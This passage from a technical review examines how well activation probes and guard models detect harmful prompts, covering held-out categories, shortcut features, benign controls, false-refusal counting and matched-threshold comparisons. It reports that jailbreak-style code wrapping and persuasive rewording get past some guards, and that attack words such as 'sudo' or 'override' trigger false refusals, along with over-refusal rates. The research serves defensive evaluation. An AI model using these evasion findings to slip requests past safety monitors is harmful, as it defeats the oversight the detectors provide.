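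This is only indirect evidence about detectors. When asked, the pruned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the weights for producing harm were largely different from those for detecting it. Detection could have its own component shared across harm categories, but the tests across categories didn't measure that.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures how closely a prompt's activations align with a learned harm direction at each layer. For harmful prompts, the alignment starts near zero, rises through the middle layers and stays high in the late ones. For benign prompts, it stays near zero on average. The pattern was the same across harm categories, paraphrases and four model families. However, the direction was learned from WildGuardMix, which covers many kinds of harm, so the results don't show how well it would work on a kind left out of training.

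### Evidence for signals specific to a category

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in a chat model's activations for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Each direction is the model's average activation on 32 prompts it should decline minus its average on 32 benign prompts. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

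Four of the 11 kinds are types of sensitive request from the SorryBench benchmark: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, directions from different samples of the same type had similarities of 0.98 to 0.99. Directions from different types had similarities from 0.73 (inappropriate topics and professional advice) to 0.92 (hate speech and crimes). Most of the much lower values in the study involve refusals unrelated to safety, such as declining a question because it is incomplete.

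The gap is real but probably a little exaggerated. SorryBench has only 50 hate-speech prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14 of them, which raises the similarity within that type.

A simple model shows what these similarities could mean for a detector trained on one category and tested on another. Suppose that, along the new category's own direction, harmful prompts average three standard deviations above benign ones. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. A detector that uses another category's direction keeps only part of that gap, equal to the cosine between the two:

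| Cosine similarity | ROC-AUC on the new category | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 91% |
| 0.92 | 0.97 | 87% |
| 0.73 | 0.94 | 71% |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 44% |

A detector can therefore reach a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on a held-out category even if a substantial part of what it learned is specific to the training categories. This specificity mainly causes it to miss harmful prompts at a strict threshold.

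Joad and colleagues also found a large shared part. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal, and most of the features recurred across kinds. They report that 893 features appear in all 11 lists for Gemma's middle layer. That cannot be right, because two of the lists share only 767 features in their own table, but even 767 would be a large overlap.

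A direction built from several harm categories seems to isolate what they share better than a direction built from one. Deleting the hate-speech direction from Gemma's activations turned only 0.4% of refusals in a mixed test set into non-refusals. Deleting a direction built from a mixture of categories turned between 43% and 79% on average, depending on how the mixture was chosen. If the same applies to detection, a detector trained on nine harm categories should handle a tenth better than a detector trained on only one.

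These directions come from the position just before the reply, so they mostly concern refusing. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues took activations at the end of the user's text instead. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar topic and form. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless one replaces the cannabis with heirloom tomatoes. They used 100 pairs for each of 11 categories, plus an extra set drawn from all of them.

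The average difference within a category's pairs gives a category vector v, and the extra set gives a general harm vector. With g for the general vector scaled to length 1, the part specific to the category is:

r = v − (v · g) g

This remainder r is perpendicular to general harm. If it contained only topic information, adding it to a model's activations for a harmless instruction should not make the model classify the instruction as harmful. The researchers tested this on three chat models by adding r and asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The remainders for hate and adult content produced the most "harmful" answers in every model. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. Those for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect, so they appear to contain mostly topic information.

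This suggests that a detector that relies on general harm should lose more performance on hate, where some of the signal lies outside the general direction, than on fraud. The researchers did not test this prediction, and earlier results are mixed. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe had its lowest held-out ROC-AUC on discrimination, but Islam and Surdeanu's classifier lost most on copyright, which this taxonomy places under economic harm. The matched pairs also don't control for alarming words, because the harmful prompts mention a "virus" or a "stolen ID" and their partners don't. Some of what the researchers call general harm could be a response to such words.

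### Three tests for shortcuts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes learn surface patterns instead of harm. They trained classifiers on the final-layer activations of seven chat models, each time using one harmful dataset and one benign one. On new prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98%. They then trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested on three other datasets. Converted from accuracies, the shares of prompts flagged include:

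| Model and harmful training data | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Wang and colleagues describe the falls in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but some falls on Dolly were as small as 4 points. On the two harmful datasets, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these falls, because with ForbiddenQuestions in training, the probes on six of the seven models flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of harmless Dolly prompts. One likely reason is that the probes learned to tell questions from instructions, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench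 and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions.

**Word counts.** Their first study replaced the probe with naive Bayes, a method that uses only how often words and short phrases occur. It scores a prompt by adding up, over its words:

log( frequency of the word in harmful prompts / frequency in benign prompts )

On new prompts from the training datasets, naive Bayes had an accuracy of 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. A detector can therefore do well on the ordinary test without any understanding of harm. The probe doesn't necessarily use word counts as naive Bayes does, since two methods can give the same answers for different reasons.

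**Harmless prompts with the same pattern.** The second study is more direct. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A detector that responds only to harm should pass the new version. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts, compared with at least 98.6% of the originals. (The paper gives "accuracies" of 8% to 37% for the cleaned prompts, meaning the share classified as benign, though its caption misdescribes them as high.)

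The sentence pattern alone was therefore often enough to trigger a flag. The words also mattered, since replacing them stopped the probes from flagging between 8% and 37% of the prompts. Nothing in the training data taught the probes to ignore the pattern, because every prompt from the harmful benchmark was harmful. Some of the cleaned text is also odd, and a probe trained on ordinary benign prompts might flag nonsense. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o suggest turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

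In the third study, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, changing the wording but keeping the harmless meaning. The probes classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as benign. The researchers conclude that the original sentence pattern caused the false alarms, but paraphrasing could also have repaired odd sentences or made the prompts more like Alpaca, whose text also came from a language model. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have been a useful control, because probes that depended on the pattern should have missed many of them.

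The third study also tested the probes on the harmless questions from XSTest, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to alarming words, but the form of the questions could also explain it. A question such as how to kill a Python process has the form "how to do something", which their previous experiment had shown to matter. Asking how to stop a Python process would separate the two explanations, because it keeps the form but removes the alarming word.

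Other work does show detectors responding to single words. Mishra and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, but a detector based on the model's activations at the end of the user's text wrongly flagged it. Such words are also very common in the training material. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that harm datasets overuse alarming cues, which produces many near-duplicate prompts.

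### How far the criticism reaches

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the chat models whether each prompt was harmful. The models correctly identified 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, with almost no false alarms on Alpaca or Dolly. The models could therefore recognise harm in those datasets even though the probes on their activations failed to. The researchers did not repeat this test with the cleaned prompts, so it's unclear how much the models' answers depend on the same cues.

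Training on more than two datasets helps a lot. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on a dozen safety datasets at a time and tested them on one left out. On a new source, the direction for malicious prompts had a ROC-AUC of 0.93 for a Llama model, 0.96 for a Qwen model and 0.74 for a Gemma model. Adding an instruction after the user's text that asked the model to classify the input raised the Gemma figure to 0.93. So the near-total failures in Wang and colleagues' tests came partly from their narrow training data.

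The wording of that instruction hardly affected how well the probes ranked prompts. On Llama, asking for a label of "A" or "B" raised the average ROC-AUC on unseen datasets by 3.6 points, and asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised it by 3.8. David and Fomin present this as evidence against a trigger-word shortcut. It does rule out the words "malicious" and "benign" in the instruction as the source of the gain, but the probes could still have used alarming words in the users' prompts. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

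A probe can also pick up the model's tendency to refuse. Gemma 3 12B declined the request about "murdering" synonyms, and in Mishra and colleagues' test the detector flagged it only at the position just before the reply, apparently reflecting the model's mistaken refusal. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that the prompts monitors caught were mostly ones the model refused, both across 647 harmful prompts and within each harm category. A probe's success on a held-out category could therefore come largely from the model's safety training.

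### What each explanation predicts

These explanations predict different results when a tester holds out a category such as malware:

| What the detector has learned | Harmful malware request | Benign question about malware |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | Flags it | Passes it |
| The topics in its training data | Misses it, unless a training topic is similar | Passes it, with the same exception |
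| Alarming words | Flags it if it contains words such as "steal" | Flags it if it contains them too |
| The phrasing of harm benchmarks | Flags it if it has that phrasing | Flags it if it has that phrasing |
| Whether the model will refuse | Flags it if the model refuses | Flags it if the model wrongly refuses |

A low detection rate on malware counts against the detector having learned harm in general, although a threshold set too high would also cause one. A high detection rate is harder to interpret, since only the topic explanation clearly predicts a low one. Suppose a detector's score is:

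score = a × harm + b × phrasing + c × alarming words

Each feature is 1 if the prompt has it and 0 if it doesn't. A malware request from a benchmark often has all three, and a recipe request has none. When the malware request has all three, the two scores differ by a + b + c, which doesn't determine a. A detector with a = 3 and b = c = 0 responds only to harm, while one with b = 3 and a = c = 0 responds only to the benchmark's phrasing. Both have a perfect ROC-AUC when the benign prompts are recipes. Holding out malware doesn't distinguish them, because the benchmark's other prompts remain in training.

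A benign question about malware with the same phrasing and alarming words scores b + c. The harmful request then scores higher only by a, so the detector that responds to harm keeps its perfect ROC-AUC and the one that responds to phrasing falls to 0.5. The benign question needs to match the harmful request closely, because any remaining difference in wording gives the detector another shortcut. A tester can also rewrite the harmful request in ordinary language without alarming words. Its score should stay high if a is large and fall if the original score came mostly from b or c.

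Bosco and Srinivasan's held-out test on XSTest comes closest to measuring whether detectors learn shared signs of harm. XSTest's harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones, so a detector relying on phrasing or alarming words could not easily reach their average ROC-AUC of 0.95. Wang and colleagues' probes, however, flagged 40% to 80% of those harmless prompts. The two studies used different language models and trained on different benign prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan's training data included harmless prompts with alarming words, which made those words a poor guide to the label, whereas Wang and colleagues' benign prompts were ordinary instructions. Even Bosco and Srinivasan's score could partly reflect the model's tendency to refuse, which also separates many of XSTest's harmful prompts from its harmless ones.

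## Benign controls and how false refusals are counted

A false-alarm rate depends on the benign prompts as much as on the detector. The same is true of ROC-AUC, because it is calculated from pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt. Testers use four main kinds of benign control, and each exposes a different error.

| Control | Example | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | Give three tips for staying healthy | Flagging everyday requests, often because the threshold is too low |
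| Harmless prompt that sounds alarming | How do I kill a Python process? | Reacting to single words |
| Same-topic twin of a harmful prompt | Explain how ransomware locks files | Reacting to the topic |
| Harmless prompt in jailbreak-style wrapping | A request for a soup recipe inside a code-completion task | Reacting to the way the request arrives |

### Ordinary and alarming prompts

Alpaca is the usual source of ordinary instructions. Its prompts are plentiful, but they differ from harm benchmarks in ways unrelated to harm. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, compared with about one Alpaca prompt in a thousand. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation separated the two sets with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from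 every prompt before training a detector.

XSTest supplies 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and *OR-Bench* (2024) supplies about 80,000. Its developers generated 2,000 harmful seed prompts in each of ten categories, removed duplicates, rewrote each remaining seed five ways, and used an automatic moderator to select the safe rewrites. An early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of these prompts and Claude 2.1 refused 73%, but newer models refused far fewer. The developers therefore added OR-Bench-Hard-1K, about a thousand safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had rejected.

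The full set and the hard set are different controls. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) plotted both in the activation spaces of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The full set lay close to ordinary benign prompts, while the hard set lay closer to harmful ones. A probe could therefore pass the full set almost as easily as it passes Alpaca.

Refusal rates on the hard set overstate how often models refuse alarming but harmless prompts in general, because its developers selected prompts that models had refused. This selection probably also let in more labelling mistakes, since models tend to refuse harmful prompts that the moderator wrongly passed as safe.

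### When the alarming control is easier

Harmless prompts that sound alarming are not always harder for a detector to distinguish from harmful ones than ordinary prompts are. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, built a detector from 200 Alpaca prompts and no harmful ones. It finds the main direction along which the Alpaca activations vary, measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's activation, and gives a high score to any unusual angle. On six versions of two small Qwen models, the ROC-AUC for separating AdvBench's harmful prompts from other Alpaca prompts was 0.937 to 0.964. For separating them from XSTest's alarming-sounding but harmless prompts, it was 1.000.

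The perfect score is probably partly due to surface features. In the Qwen3.5 models it held at every layer, including the earliest, where activations reflect little more than the words and punctuation. The detector also uses the activation at the prompt's last token, which in AdvBench is a full stop unless the tester removes it. A shared last token would help explain why the angles of harmful prompts varied so little, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians compared with 0.27 for Alpaca. Alpaca is also more varied than XSTest, so a detector that flags unusual prompts has more chances to flag one by mistake.

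The study chose each model's layer by its score on the evaluation prompts, which slightly inflates the Alpaca results. The choice can't have mattered much, since the best and worst layers differed by less than 0.08.

Llorente-Saguer's study with the punctuation removed used 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts to find a harm direction in each of 12 small models. The average ROC-AUCs were:

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
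|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

XSTest was again the easier control. But in the same study, the guard model ShieldGemma's detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate were worst when the benign prompts came from XSTest. The probes in *False Sense of Security* also did badly on XSTest's harmless questions. A tester therefore can't assume that one control is the hardest for every detector.

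The table also leaves out the closest controls available. It includes JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests but not the benign twins that come with them.

### Same-topic twins

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) measured how much twins change the result. For each of five chat models, a probe learned the direction from the average of 100 Alpaca prompts to the average of 100 AdvBench prompts. Schwarz used another 100 prompts from each dataset to choose the layer, and set the threshold at the score that 95% of those AdvBench prompts exceeded. The probe and threshold then stayed fixed for every test.

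The main test set had 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. For instance, a request to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation shares most of its vocabulary with a request to adapt the program for an attack. Language models wrote the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them. The last row of the table is for a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same data.

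| Detector | ROC-AUC, AdvBench against XSTest | ROC-AUC on twins | Harmful twins flagged | Harmless twins flagged | XSTest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0% |
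| Word TF-IDF | 0.976 | 0.535 | 72.9% | 65.7% | 4.8% |

The Llama probe flagged 139 of the 140 twins and none of the 250 XSTest prompts. Many XSTest prompts use alarming words to ask about innocent topics, so a detector that passes XSTest may still wrongly flag harmless requests on dangerous topics.

The probes did pick up some of the difference between twins, scoring the harmful request above its partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. But the topic raises or lowers both scores in a pair together, so a single threshold works poorly across topics. For example, if a weapons pair scores 0.9 and 0.8 and a fraud pair scores 0.5 and 0.4, both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless weapons request.

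Schwarz tried choosing a better threshold by cross-validation on the twins, but the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33% (guessing would give 50%). More flexible classifiers, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, flagged at most 21% of the harmless twins but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The training data explains much of this failure. Classifiers trained on some of the twins and tested on others had ROC-AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the three models that Schwarz tried. Training on a broader collection of 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, with no twins from the test, also helped a great deal. The two best methods trained this way caught 87% to 97% of the harmful twins and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. These methods also changed how the probes processed the activations, so the broader data may not account for all of the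 improvement.

Twins can also contain shortcuts. Training the word classifier on twins raised its ROC-AUC on other twins from 0.535 to 0.955, so most of the labels could still be predicted from wording. A language model that checked the pairs judged that both requests had the same form only 72% of the time. Some of the success from training on twins may therefore come from patterns in how the models wrote them.

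### Harmless requests in suspicious wrapping

A detector that catches jailbreaks may be reacting to the jailbreak's format. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on CodeAttack, which turns a request into a program for the chat model to complete. The guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain language but only 43.4% of the same requests in code. One of them, Llama Guard 3, blocked 94% in either form, but putting harmless requests in the same code raised the share it flagged from 10% to 61%. Much of its apparent resistance to the attack could therefore have come from reacting to the code itself.

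Defences against prompt injection can react to even simpler cues, such as a question's position in the prompt. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, placed two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defence, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. Injected instructions often come late in a prompt, so the defence had apparently trained the model to refuse whatever came second. Some of the counted refusals may be cases where the model ignored the second question, since such defences train a model to disregard added instructions.

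They also inserted single words that are common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", into harmless prompts. One such word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while random technical terms of similar length did not have this effect. Any inserted word makes a prompt slightly odd, so without the random terms the tester couldn't tell whether the trigger word or the oddness caused the extra refusals.

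### False alarms and false refusals

A detector's false alarm and a system's false refusal are different events. The chat model behind the detector can refuse a harmless prompt that the detector passed. If the detector flags a share a of benign prompts, the chat model alone would refuse a share m, and both would reject a share b, then for a system that refuses every flagged prompt:

false-refusal rate = a + m − b

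Zhang and colleagues could separate the guard's refusals from the chat model's because their system answered every blocked prompt with the same fixed text. The chat model Qwen2.5-VL, with no guard, refused 25.8% of a set of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Adding the guard model WildGuard raised the rate to 48.2%. Another chat model, InternVL3, refused 59.8% with no guard and 59.3% with Llama Guard 3. Someone who saw only the 59.3% figure might blame Llama Guard 3 for refusals that came almost entirely from InternVL3.

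A false-alarm rate can also be low because the detector never received the request. Half of the controls in this experiment had the request inside an image, and four of the five guards could process only text. Those four blocked none of the harmless images. In an earlier version of the test, Zhang and colleagues accidentally left the request in the text field as well, and a text-only guard blocked 74%. Harmless controls need the same format as the harmful prompts, because otherwise the two rates are measured on different kinds of input.

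### How refusals are counted

A detector's false alarms are easier to count than a chat model's refusals, because each detector score is either above or below the threshold, while a chat model's replies have to be interpreted.

Phrase matching, the method that takes the least effort, searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". It counts "I'm sorry to hear about your back, try these stretches" as a refusal and misses "Let's talk about something else". It can also fail when a model objects and then complies. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes this pattern in the largest Gemma 3 model, which opened with a strong ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful material. A phrase list that included the disclaimer's wording would count that reply as a refusal. Phrase matching is reliable for a guard's fixed refusal text, since there is only one phrase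 to find.

A second language model can judge whether a reply is a refusal. OR-Bench has the judge label each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal, or an indirect refusal, which includes replies that change the subject or suggest something else. Zhang and colleagues counted both kinds of refusal. Any attempt to answer counts as a direct answer, even if it is inaccurate, so a model that gives useless answers to sensitive questions can have a false-refusal rate of zero.

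When a prompt is in code or an image, a chat model often repeats the request without answering it. A judge could take the repetition for an answer, which would make the false-refusal rate too low. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to count repetitions and irrelevant replies as indirect refusals. This catches unhelpful replies, but it also counts a failure to understand the prompt as a refusal.

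They compared their judge with human labels on 100 replies to harmless prompts. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79. They also tried a panel of 26 judge models, which agreed on whether a defence raised or lowered the rates but disagreed on the rates themselves. Differences between two systems are therefore safer to report than either system's rate, provided the same judge scored both.

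A model may partially refuse a question by answering part of it and declining the rest. OR-Bench's three classes don't include partial refusals, and a judge that can only choose "accepted" or "refused" has to put them in one of those two. Suppose that out of 100 replies to harmless prompts, 80 are full answers, 8 are partial refusals, 7 change the subject and 5 refuse outright. The false-refusal rate is 5% if only outright refusals count, 12% if changes of subject also count, and 20% if partial refusals count too. A paper that gives a single rate should state which of these it counted.

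A refusal is false only if the prompt was harmless, so mislabelled controls can inflate the false-refusal rate. Deniz and colleagues had two people check 200 of their benign prompts, and both marked 198 as benign. The other two prompts concerned clinical terms for suicide methods and ways of hiding narcotics. A labelling error rate of about 1% matters little when a model refuses 20% of the prompts, but it could account for half of a 2% false-refusal rate.

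### Balance across categories

The mix of topics in a control set can change the false-refusal rate as much as a change of model can. Deniz and colleagues generated harmless questions close to the boundary of what models refuse, using Wikipedia as source material, and tested 24 chat models on them. Average refusal rates by category included:

| Category | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Hate and discrimination | 16.3% |
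| Sensitive history and politics | 13.3% |
| Illegal activities | 3.3% |
| Unethical behaviour | 2.5% |

The overall rate is the average of the category rates, weighted by each category's share of the prompts. A set with nine prompts on illegal activities for every one on hate would give 4.6%, while the reverse proportions would give 15.0%, though the models' behaviour is unchanged.

The order of the categories by refusal rate isn't fixed either. *OVERT* (2025) adapted OR-Bench prompts for image generators and tested Google's Imagen 3 on 50 to 100 prompts per category. Imagen 3 refused 6.5% of the harmless prompts about discrimination, 35.3% of those about illegal activities and 72.0% of those about sexual content. A tester therefore can't correct an unbalanced control set with rates measured on another system.

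Unbalanced sets are easy to create by accident. OR-Bench-Hard is sorted by category, and Zhang and colleagues found that its first 100 prompts covered only two of its ten categories. They repeated the benign half of their experiment with 30 prompts from each category. The false-refusal rate without a guard barely changed for Qwen2.5-VL, from 26% to 25.8%, but rose from 53% to 59.8% for InternVL3. No comparison between defences changed direction, so the original slice had distorted the measured rates more than the conclusions.

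A balanced benchmark can still rank models differently from another benchmark. Deniz and colleagues compared how their benign prompts and several older sets ranked the same models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Their ranking had a tau of 0.60 with OR-Bench's and −0.16 with XSTest's, and the latter is indistinguishable from no relationship. A developer who chose between two models by their XSTest results could easily make a different choice with OR-Bench.

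### Benign prompts from the held-out topic

A held-out-category test needs harmless prompts on the held-out topic. Without them, a detector that flags 80% of harmful malware requests and only 1% of Alpaca prompts could be responding either to harm or to anything about malware.

Testing on harmless prompts from the other categories doesn't distinguish these two cases. A detector trained on harmless questions about fraud, for example, may have learned to recognize them, so its false-alarm rate on similar questions measures performance on a familiar topic.

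A new topic can also cause false alarms just because it is new. The detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* trains only on Alpaca, so every harm category is new to it and it flags whatever looks unusual. It could detect most malware requests but also flag harmless technical questions that are rare in Alpaca. Li and colleagues found a related effect in models fine-tuned against prompt injection, which lost up to 40% of their accuracy on harmless questions from topics outside the defence's training data. Accuracy can fall for reasons other than refusal, so this is only indirect evidence of false alarms.

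The number of harmless prompts in a category limits how precisely the test can measure a detector's false-alarm rate. JailbreakBench has ten per category, and if a detector flags none of them, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to 31%. Schwarz's harmless twins number seven per category, and four of the five probes flagged all seven in at least one category. For a category chosen in advance, that result would put the false-alarm rate above roughly 59%, but it is weaker evidence when the category is picked as the worst of ten.

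A low false-refusal rate on ordinary prompts does not show how often a detector flags harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Suppose that 1% of a company's harmless traffic comes from professional malware analysts, and that its detector flags 98.6% of their prompts, as the Llama probe did with harmless twins, but only 0.5% of everything else. The overall false-refusal rate would be about 1.5%, even though the system would refuse nearly every request from the analysts.

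## Detectors compared at the same false-alarm rate

When two detectors run at the thresholds their developers chose, the one with the higher detection rate may be better at recognising harm, or it may just flag more prompts, harmful or benign. In the list of eight malware prompts used to explain ROC-AUC, lowering the threshold from 0.92 to 0.65 lets the same detector catch three of the four harmful prompts instead of one, but it also wrongly flags one benign prompt, up from none.

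In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on cases that broke or followed written regulations. One guard model, Qwen3Guard, had an F1 score of 0.158 at its own threshold and 0.804 after they reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs. Its ROC-AUC was 0.908 at both thresholds, because the reset didn't change how it ranked the cases.

Changing the instructions of a detector with no adjustable threshold can raise or lower both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, as moving a threshold would. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge prompts under four versions of the instructions. One version caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of benign prompts, while another caught 93% and flagged 18.9%. These figures aren't enough to rank those two versions. A third version caught 23.5% and flagged 0.5%, so it was better than the first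 on both measures, and that comparison doesn't require matching their false-alarm rates.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Latent Guard, a detector built from a chat model's activations, and compared it with Llama Guard 3 without setting their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate. Latent Guard caught 75.0% of the persuasively worded harmful prompts that had got past Qwen2 7B, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. Latent Guard also made fewer mistakes on harmless XSTest prompts that Qwen2 had wrongly refused. But those prompts had no persuasive framing, so they don't show how many harmless persuasive prompts Latent Guard would flag.

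### The matched-rate procedure

A fair comparison gives every detector the same allowance of false alarms:

1. Choose a set of benign prompts and the number k of them that each detector may flag. If one detector gives only verdicts, as a chat model's refusals do, k is the number it flags.
2. For each detector that gives scores, find the lowest threshold at which it flags no more than k benign prompts.
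3. Apply that threshold to the harmful prompts and compare the shares caught.
4. For an interval, use a paired bootstrap and repeat steps 2 and 3 on each resample.

ROC-AUC needs no threshold either, but it also counts performance at false-alarm rates that no operator would accept.

### Fifteen chat models and 2,248 reworded prompts

Mishra and colleagues used this procedure to test whether a chat model's activations reveal more harm than its refusals do. They studied 15 open chat models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2, with up to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they built 38 activation-based detectors that differed in method, training prompts and the position of the activations they used.

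Latent Guard is the simplest of the methods. It averages the activations of 100 harmful prompts and of 100 harmless ones at every layer ℓ, giving the means μ⁺ and μ⁻. A new prompt x with activations h then gets the score:

score(x) = average over ℓ of [ cos(h(x), μ⁺) − cos(h(x), μ⁻) ]

The other methods include linear probes, small neural networks and directions built to predict refusal.

On 600 new prompts from the training sources, every activation-based detector had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.998, and even TF-IDF had 0.96 to 0.98. This test was too easy to separate them, so the researchers assembled 2,248 prompts whose wording points to the wrong label:

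| Rewording | Label | Prompts | Refused by the median model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang, dialect, misspellings, technical terms | Harmful | 662 | 65% |
| A persuasive argument around the request | Harmful | 750 | 5% |
| Jailbreak-style wrapping | Harmful | 300 | 24% |
| Jailbreak-style wrapping | Benign | 300 | 4% |
| Ordinary instruction with violent or criminal words added | Benign | 236 | 4% |

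The median model refused 32.1% of all the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the benign ones. For each model, the researchers set every detector's threshold to flag as many benign prompts as that model refused. The medians over the 15 models were:

| Detector | Training prompts | ROC-AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of the user's text | 200 | 0.62 | 22.5% |
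| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 200 | 0.779 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the user's text | 4,000 | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Neural-network probe, end of the user's text | 4,000 | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| TF-IDF | 4,000 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 4,000 | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embeddings, neural network | 4,000 | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta's own | 0.811 | 39.5% |

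When applied at the end of the user's text, its published position, Latent Guard caught clearly fewer harmful prompts than the model's refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and clearly more in none. When applied just before the reply, it caught clearly more than the refusals did in 12 models and clearly fewer in none. In this later position, it also caught more than the linear probe did at the end of the text, although its ROC-AUC was lower.

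At the matched rate, Llama Guard 3 beat the published Latent Guard on all 15 models, which also reverses the earlier result. Persuasive framing hardly affected how Llama Guard 3 ranked prompts, but it pushed their scores below the guard's own threshold. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasive prompts whose plain versions it had flagged. Its 17.8% in the original comparison was therefore probably due largely to its threshold.

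### Text baselines trained on the same prompts

The TF-IDF and sentence-embedding classifiers were trained on the same prompts as the 4,000-prompt probes, so differences in training data could not explain any lead the probes had over them. The linear probe and logistic regression on sentence embeddings differed only in how they represented a prompt, and they caught nearly the same share of harmful requests.

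The chat models' activations had a clear advantage only on persuasively framed prompts, and only with the largest training set. In that case, the linear probe's ROC-AUC was 0.11 higher than that of logistic regression on embeddings, and the gap was clear in all 15 models.

Other studies have also found text baselines hard to beat. Sadhu and colleagues left out each of eleven collections in turn, and their activation-based detector and a TF-IDF classifier both averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.728. However, the activation-based detector did much better on regulatory cases (0.783 against 0.523) and much worse on legal questions (0.549 against 0.865). *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that lead on an independent set.

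### Where the gain over refusal comes from

A detector can differ from the model's refusals in two ways. It can miss harmful prompts that the model refused, and it can catch harmful prompts that the model answered. Let r be the share of harmful prompts the model refuses, and let h(ref) and h(ans) be the detector's detection rates on the refused and answered ones. Then:

gain = (1 − r) × h(ans) − r × (1 − h(ref))

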